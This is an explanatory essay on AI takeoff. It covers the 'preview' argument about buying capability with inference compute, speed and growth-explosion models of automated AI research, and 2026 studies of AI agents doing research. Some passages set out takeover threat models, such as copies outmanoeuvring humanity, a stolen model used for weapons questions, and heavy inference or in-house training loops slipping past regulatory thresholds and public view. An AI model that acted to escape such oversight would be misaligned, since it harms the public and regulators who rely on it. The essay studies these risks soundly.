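Suppose an expert can solve a problem in a month. A less able person who has failed to solve it for 20 years will probably not succeed even with another 20. Critics of the preview argument expect AI models to get stuck in the same way, long before they have used the enormous amounts of time some previews require.

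The critics also compare the speeds of models and people. A language model writes about 100 tokens a second and can run all day. If a person thinks at one token a second for eight hours a day, the model produces (100 × 24)/(1 × 8) = 300 times as many tokens per day. At that rate, a month of human thought comes to 30 × 8 × 3,600 = 864,000 tokens.

The table shows how long a model would spend on the same problem if it needed more tokens than the person. The cost is based on Astra's price of $50 per million tokens written and leaves out the cost of reading earlier text.

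| Tokens needed, compared with the person | Total tokens | Model's time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 0.86 million | 2.4 hours | $43 |
| 10 times as many | 8.6 million | 1 day | $432 |
| 300 times as many | 259 million | 30 days | $12,960 |
| 1,000 times as many | 864 million | 100 days | $43,200 |

Even a model that needs ten times as many tokens finishes in a day. It would be slower than the person only if it needed more than 300 times as many and could still make progress after writing that many. The critics think this is true of few problems. If they are right, models will usually solve a problem faster than people do or not solve it at all. The same would apply to AI research, so the first models able to do it would speed it up immediately.

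The 720-fold preview falls just inside the slow range. If the successor could solve the one-month problem with as many tokens as the person, it would take 2.4 hours and the older model would take 72 days. But previewing a model with only ten times more training takes about 27 times as much computation, so the older model would finish in less than three days. That is much slower than its successor but still much faster than a human.

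A model can become too expensive before it becomes too slow. A person earning $8,000 a month would be cheaper once the model needed more than about 185 times as many tokens.

The speed advantage depends on a guess about how many tokens a second human thought is equivalent to. If the rate were three instead of one, the advantage would fall from 300 times to 100 times. The advantage also applies only to thinking, so a problem that needs two weeks of laboratory work will still take at least two weeks.

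Some evidence supports the critics' prediction. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the amount of uninterrupted human labour that it can replace with a 50 per cent success rate. Kwa, a main author of the study that introduced the measure, stresses in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that this is not how long the model itself works. He reports that AIs are usually much faster than humans when they solve a task. Astra's disproof of the first Erdős conjecture also fits the prediction. It took 27 hours, which corresponds to about 11 months of human work at the 300-fold rate.

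But these examples include only successes. A model that would have succeeded after running for 1,000 times as long counts as a failure unless someone lets it run that long. So the examples can't show how many problems a model could solve, but more slowly than a person.

### Forty years or ten thousand months

Defenders of the preview argument object that comparing 20 years with 40 shows little, because if gains follow the logarithm of time, one doubling never adds much. In the earlier invented example, where each tenfold increase in tokens added 30 points, a doubling adds only 9. They would rather ask whether someone who has failed for 100 months could succeed in 10,000, which is more than 800 years. At the same rate, that increase would add 60 points. Nobody lives long enough to try it, so our intuitions about people who persist without success may be a poor guide to what that much time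 could achieve.

Human experience does cover a wide range of timescales, though. A 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year is 40,000 times as long as a two-hour attempt. Some problems are solved after decades of work, often because people split them into easier ones. The critics say that such problems were not as difficult as they seemed. Their concern is with problems that are hard to split, where someone has to hold a long argument together. They also doubt that both people in the defenders' comparison could exist, because if a capable person needs 800 years for a problem, probably nobody else can solve it in a month.

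The critics can accept that returns are logarithmic over some range, since they claim only that returns plateau before the times in question. Earlier results mostly support them. In Hex, search could make up for at most about a 40-fold shortfall in training, and GovAI notes that gains from inference-time compute often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Forethought, however, points to OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much computation as the small reasoning model o1-mini without reaching a plateau. But that comparison covers several models with different training, so it doesn't show how much any one of them could improve by thinking longer.

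There is little direct evidence about reasoning at the relevant lengths. Ord points out that the usual curves stop before the limit on how much text a model can read at once, which is a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Past that limit, software has to compress the earlier text, and Ord presumes that the model then does worse than the first part of the curve would suggest. Only the first row of the table fits within a million tokens. The competitive programming system described earlier used 7.6 million tokens per problem, but it divided the work among 16 threads.

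The performance of a given model with given software probably levels off as it uses more computation, often before it matches that of a much better model. Developers can raise that limit by changing the model or the software. Forethought says that getting past a plateau takes substantial research time, so someone who only buys 100,000 times more computation may be unable to use most of it.

### Fewer copies or slower ones

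An older worry about AI was that whoever trained the first human-level system could immediately use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year each. The copies might outmanoeuvre humanity by thinking faster and coordinating better, without being qualitatively smarter than people. This seemed less plausible when o3 turned out to cost thousands of dollars per visual puzzle. Some safety researchers then worried less about speed and collective superintelligence, at least in the first generation of such systems, and slightly more about quality superintelligence.

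The high price of inference-time reasoning is less reassuring about a fast takeoff than it looks. If each task cost 1,000 times more than expected, the number of copies would fall from several hundred million to several hundred thousand, which is still an enormous research staff. Epoch AI also roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability drops by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a thousandfold excess would disappear in three to four and a half years.

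Ord made a similar argument in an essay for Forethought in February 2025 and revised it for GovAI that October. He starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model can then run millions of copies of it. If companies use 100 times as much computation on each task to get better answers, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks.

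The revised version adds that the loss could instead appear as lower speed. Amodei estimated that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Slowed by a factor of 100, they would work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed. Cutting the number of copies reduces the total work done per day as much as cutting their speed by the same factor, but speed matters more when steps must happen in order. Ten thousand copies at 100 times human speed can finish a long chain of steps much sooner than a million copies at human speed.

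Ord also expects the first human-level systems to cost more, possibly more than the people they could replace. Researchers could then study these systems, and politicians could see them demonstrated, before they transformed the economy. The o3 result fits this expectation well, because people could solve the same puzzles far more cheaply. Astra's mathematics is harder to judge. Including failed attempts, each solution in the original Erdős run cost about $10,000. That is little more than a month's pay for the person in the example above, and a mathematician might easily spend longer than a month on such a problem.

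High prices do not guarantee a warning, because someone could use 100,000 times the normal computation on a few important tasks without anyone else knowing. By Ord's rule of thumb, they would get the performance of a model with about 3,000 times more training. The revised essay gives the example of someone who steals a model to get a few answers about chemical or biological weapons. The expense of running the model for millions of customers would hardly matter to them.

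Laws may not cover these uses either. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ord calculates that a model trained with 10^24 could perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much computation per answer. The extra duties would then apply to a weaker model but not to this one, unless regulators also considered how people use a model after training.

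### Thinking time inside the training process

Ord draws nearly opposite conclusions about inference that companies use during training. In this approach, each new model learns from the previous model's long reasoning, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches. Each round might be much shorter than the gap between major pre-training runs, so general AI could arrive sooner.

Outsiders would also see less of the progress. Forethought notes that a model improved in this way would exceed the EU's threshold, but that the law requires oversight only when the company deploys it. Even if the takeoff were gradual inside the company, with a small improvement each round, the public would see one large jump at release.

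Ord is not sure the method would work for language models. It might level off quickly, need ever larger networks, or take years of engineering.

Companies have since scaled up both uses of inference. At deployment, customers can now choose how much effort a model puts in. GovAI cites reports that, in training, OpenAI used many runs of o1 to produce data for o3, and xAI used roughly as much computation for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training. Ord took Grok 4's modest improvement as inconclusive evidence that such training adds little compared with longer thinking at deployment.

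The 2026 results point the other way. Longer thinking can't explain why Astra, even with its reasoning switched off, did so much better than Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness. The companies don't publish how much of their training consists of inference, so the gap may be due more to a larger network or better data than to the loop Ord described.

Astra's repeated failures on Erdős problems that had solutions two months later also gave little warning of those solutions. But its attempts cost only about $1,000 each on average, three or four times the original budget, so they did not test the preview argument, which concerns a hundredfold increase in spending.

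### Smooth, slow and late

People often call a takeoff "slow" when they mean that it is smooth, with abilities improving without sudden jumps. A slow takeoff is one in which a long time passes between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. A late takeoff starts many years from now, and it might still be over in a week. Older usage adds to the confusion, because "slow takeoff" often meant anything that took months or years instead of hours or days.

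*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares progress in AI to the face of Mount Everest, which rises without sudden jumps but is still very steep. It discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. METR's time horizons also rose quickly without an obvious jump. Kwa reports that they grew about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months. At that pace, models would go from day-long tasks to month-long ones in about a year and a half, though he warns that the individual measurements could be off by a factor of two or more.

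The preview argument is mainly that takeoff would be more gradual, and Tice thinks useful levels of intelligence would also become available earlier than otherwise. Tice was replying to someone who expected a slower takeoff because expensive reasoning would leave companies with tens or hundreds of thousands of AI researchers instead of millions.

Suppose, for example, that without long reasoning an ability would first appear in year 5, at $100 per task. With long reasoning, a weaker model can provide it in year 3 for $10,000 per task, and the price then falls tenfold a year, reaching the same $100 in year 5. The ability now arrives gradually over two years instead of all at once. It starts to matter sooner, but its early effects are smaller because the high price limits how many copies can run.

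The forecaster Paul Christiano argued along similar lines in 2018 that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected that "sooner" means sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Counting from today, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later. He added that the two sides can't measure from the same date, because when each expects superintelligence to become possible depends on its beliefs about how intelligence scales.

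The invented example has the same weakness, since it assumes the ability becomes cheap in year 5 regardless of what happens earlier. If companies used the expensive system in year 3 to improve their research, the ability might become cheap in year 4. The takeoff would still be smoother than without long reasoning, but it would take one year instead of two and finish a year earlier.

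## Growth models that count thinking as labour

If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, each speedup in research makes the next one come sooner. Forecasters have built growth models of this loop since the 1980s. In the simplest one, research speeds up even though the quality of thinking does not improve.

### The speed explosion

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff set out the argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996, in an article he later marked obsolete. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers. Once AI systems as able as those designers take over the work, each doubling also makes these new designers think twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the computers become infinitely fast within four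 years.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design a machine more intelligent than itself, which could then do the same. Chalmers considers the two explosions logically independent, because designers could get faster without becoming more intelligent, and each machine in a series of increasingly intelligent ones might take ten years to design the next. However, he assumes that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence, and so settles by definition a question that Hutter finds hard.

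Machines could also become faster and more intelligent at the same time. In Chalmers's example, each machine takes two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, which take just under four years by an outside clock, the machines are 1,024 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop the process before speed or intelligence became infinite, but he doubts that human thinking is anywhere near those limits.

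### From research labour to a growth rate

Most recent models concern better software, which developers can put to use much sooner than better chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces several of them to a 1995 theory by the economist Charles Jones, whose central equation is

dA/dt = k · L^a · A^(1 − b).

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much adding researchers who work at the same time helps. If a is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

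With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model is always slower than exponential. AI changes the result because better software also supplies more labour. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. With an amount of computation C, the labour is L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k · C^a · A^(1 + a − b).

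If C stays fixed, progress is proportional to A^r, where r = 1 + a − b. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, which requires a to be larger than b, so the extra researchers must speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down. The table compares two invented sets of values, assuming the first doubling of A takes one year.

| a | b | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | After 5.3 years |
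|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Takes 23% longer | Almost four doublings |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | Takes 19% less time | Infinitely many doublings |

When r is 0.7, AI researchers keep making progress but at a falling percentage rate, while at 1.3 the model reaches infinity on a particular date, called a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. He takes the date as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then.

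### More researchers or better ones?

Ord objects that A measures efficiency in this model, not intelligence. A tenfold rise in A lets the same computers run ten times as many researchers but makes none of them more able. He calls this a labour explosion, and says that nobody using the model has yet modelled an intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's terms, the model describes how a collective superintelligence might grow.

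He nevertheless thinks the model may give a lower bound on progress, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful. This is a reasonable argument about how they would divide their effort. But if experiments need more hardware than the company has, progress could be slower than the model predicts, whichever kind of research the AI chooses.

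Chan, Winter and colleagues defend the same approach in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Two of them, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. If better software makes AI cheaper to run, labour rises in proportion to A by simple arithmetic. If it makes training more efficient, a company gets better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in numbers, which they call potentially questionable.

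They add that the model could predict too little growth, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. A better mind would then be worth more than any number of researchers the model counts it as.

To estimate the speed of an explosion, they average figures from three fields of AI research, which gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. Ord's formula then gives r = 1.39. Chan and colleagues define r as a/b, which gives about the same value here and also passes 1 when a equals b. Each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months AI companies make progress ten times faster, covering a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. This assumes that AI has taken over all the research and that nothing else slows it down.

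The value of a, 1.40, is suspicious because it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Ord takes 1 as the maximum, since researchers working at the same time hinder one another. A likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimate of the researchers' contribution includes some of the computers' contribution. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r look too high. If a were 1 and b stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear. Correcting a would probably change b too, since both come from the same data. Even without a correction, though, the ranges of uncertainty for two of the three fields include values of r below 1.

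### The time each round takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, as though every small improvement immediately sped up the research. In practice, an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of each round the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a singularity.

The speed explosion reaches infinity only because its rounds keep getting shorter. If no round could take less than three months, about the length of a long training run today, the rounds would last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, so the first four years would contain five rounds instead of infinitely many. If each round doubled A, it would rise 32-fold in those four years and 16-fold every year after that. This is extremely fast, but the growth rate would stay constant from then on.

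Ord proves that a singularity requires rounds that get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and an A that grows without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n² years, all the rounds together take about 1.64 years, but if it takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity.

The most extreme kind of growth, in which A becomes infinite by a finite date, depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter, not on how much better each system is than the last. Adding the same small amount to A in each round will do this if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If every round takes a year, A stays finite on every date, however much each round adds. For example, if A starts at 1 and each round adds A², it grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over four years.

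Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall close to zero. He expects growth to accelerate while AI replaces slower human work, then settle into a fast but steady exponential, and eventually level off. He stresses that this could still be dangerous, because a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year even without a singularity.

Longer reasoning can lengthen the generation time. If AI researchers need an extra month of thought to design a better successor, the round takes a month longer, unless they can do some of that thinking while other work continues. A forecaster who combined speed and quality in one number could not tell whether the loop had become faster or slower.

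### What would an infinite score mean?

Predictions of explosive growth also depend on what A measures. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a player's strength. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, but the same progress is exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn faster-than-exponential growth into slower growth, but it can't remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit as some date approaches, so does its logarithm.

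Some measures could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, the average number of tasks a system does per mistake becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100 per cent. As with Hutter's rescaled chess scores, the infinity comes from the choice of scale. Ord says METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, so an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, not infinite intelligence.

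Present methods might not produce good work where no program can check the answers, even with unlimited computation. Ord therefore thinks that software efficiency could pass through a singularity while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

### Copies, speed or longer thought

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run by dividing the number of tokens it can generate in a day by the number one researcher would need. They put the first figure at about 10 trillion. For the second, they use 500,000, the average number of tokens models wrote in tests of AI research skills, in runs of up to eight hours. The result is 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that future expert-level systems will need no more computing power than today's. If expert-level work took 100 times as many tokens,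 the same computers could support only 200,000 researchers.

The division also leaves out how a company uses the tokens. Suppose it has 100 AI researchers, who each write a million tokens over ten days to finish a project. Better software then lets the company generate 100 times as many tokens a day.

| Use of the extra tokens | Researchers | Time per project | Tokens per project | Projects finished per day |
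|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 days | 1 million | 10 |
| More copies | 10,000 | 10 days | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Faster work | 100 | 2.4 hours | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Longer thought | 100 | 10 days | 100 million | 10 |

Thinking for longer improves the quality of researchers' work, but they finish no more projects than before and finish them no sooner. By Forethought's rule of thumb, the improvement is about what 25 times as much training would give, if accuracy has not already levelled off. The growth equation counts all three uses (more projects, faster projects and better projects) as 100 times more labour.

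Copies and speed also have different effects on progress. If a is 0.5, having 100 times as many copies multiplies progress by 100^0.5, or 10. Running the original researchers 100 times as fast multiplies it by 100, because they do in one day what would have taken them 100 days, with no extra duplication. A forecaster who entered the speed-up as more labour would underestimate its effect by a factor of ten.

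This advantage disappears if the researchers often have to wait for experiments. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a rule from computer design called Amdahl's law to scientific research. If a fraction f of the work can run S times faster and the rest can't speed up at all, the total speed-up is

1/(1 − f + f/S).

Suppose each ten-day project consists of eight days of thinking and two days of waiting for an experiment. With f = 0.8 and S = 100, the speed-up is only 4.8, and even infinitely fast thinking could not raise it above 5. The 100-fold increase in copies still gives a factor of 10 if every copy can run its own experiments. Copies do better than speed here whenever waiting takes up more than about 9 per cent of a project.

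However, copies need more equipment. If the company's experimental hardware is fully occupied, 100 times as many researchers can't run more experiments of the same size; they can only choose them better. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that an explosion from software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes such limits in a model where AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

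Thinking longer also adds proportionally less to a project's length when most of that time is spent waiting for experiments. At 100 times the original speed, the eight days of thinking take about two hours, while the experiment still takes two days. The researchers could think ten times as much about each project and still finish in 2.8 days instead of 2.1. Using speed to improve quality in this way would make each project take only about a third longer, and better-chosen experiments might more than make up for the delay.

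Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a further problem for models that rely on more copies, which is that some problems have to be solved in sequence. The usual equation leaves this out. Even with a at 0.5, a million times as many researchers always make 1,000 times as much progress. Epoch AI therefore adds a limit on how much research can happen in parallel. The more that limit matters, the more a forecaster needs to know how fast each researcher works.

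### How many copies is a better model worth?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include both the number of AI researchers and their quality. They suggest measuring effective AI labour as

K · C^γ,

where K is the computation available to run AI researchers, C is now the capability of the model, and γ (gamma) sets how many copies a gain in capability is worth. To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests, and define C as e raised to the power of a model's ECI score.

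Cunningham and colleagues take their estimate of γ, between 0.15 and 0.3, from Villalobos and Atkinson's work on trading training for inference. One more ECI point is then worth 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so one copy of the newer model would be worth 11 to about 120 copies of the older one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate is out of date and combines studies of different tasks and generations of models. A constant γ also leaves out accuracy ceilings that no number of copies could exceed.

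They then ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more human researchers or training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- the growth in software efficiency for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort, which they put at 1
- the gain in research effort from each extra ECI point, which is almost unknown
- the gain in ECI from more efficient software, at about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase.

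Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1, which requires the unknown quantity to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort per ECI point.

In their formula, that quantity equals γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If γ is 0.3, that share has to be just over half. If γ is 0.15, even spending the whole budget on AI researchers would fall slightly short. The exchange rate between training and thinking time therefore affects the takeoff forecast directly, in an unexpected direction. When longer thinking is a worse substitute for a better model, each improvement in the model is worth more copies, and the feedback is stronger.

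### Research by AI agents in 2026

These models assume that AI systems can do the work of researchers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using the research questions from two unpublished papers, which the agents could neither remember from training nor find online. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. Each paper's own authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

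They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected this. But the agents made little progress on the research questions. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction.

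Each agent spent less than half of its budget for the model, so a shortage of tokens did not cause the failures. In the growth equation, their unused tokens would count as researchers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same problems. Still, the study covers only two questions, and the reviewers had already answered those questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Companies have since released stronger models.

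Other evidence on research judgement is more favourable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of AI and human decisions about the next step in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. Choosing a good next step may be easier than noticing, days into a project, that the whole approach has failed.

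Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The pace of progress need not have risen as much. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, Amdahl's law implies that the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher if AI also helps people with the remaining work, or lower if people spend much of their time checking what AI has done.

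Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the feedback so far. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that using Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 ECI points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, that gain comes to 9 per cent per point. The model's threshold is 15 per cent per point, which would have meant a ninefold gain, and they consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback is getting stronger and could pass the threshold soon.

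It might do so even if agents remained poor at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of AI development depends on such research and how much consists of improving a score that software can measure, which agents already do well. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software, so those could accelerate while broader abilities lagged.

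This kind of acceleration might be brief. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI makes one of them 1,000 times more efficient, the total computation falls by only about half. Further progress then depends on improving the other process. If that takes the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked, running more copies of those agents may not help much.
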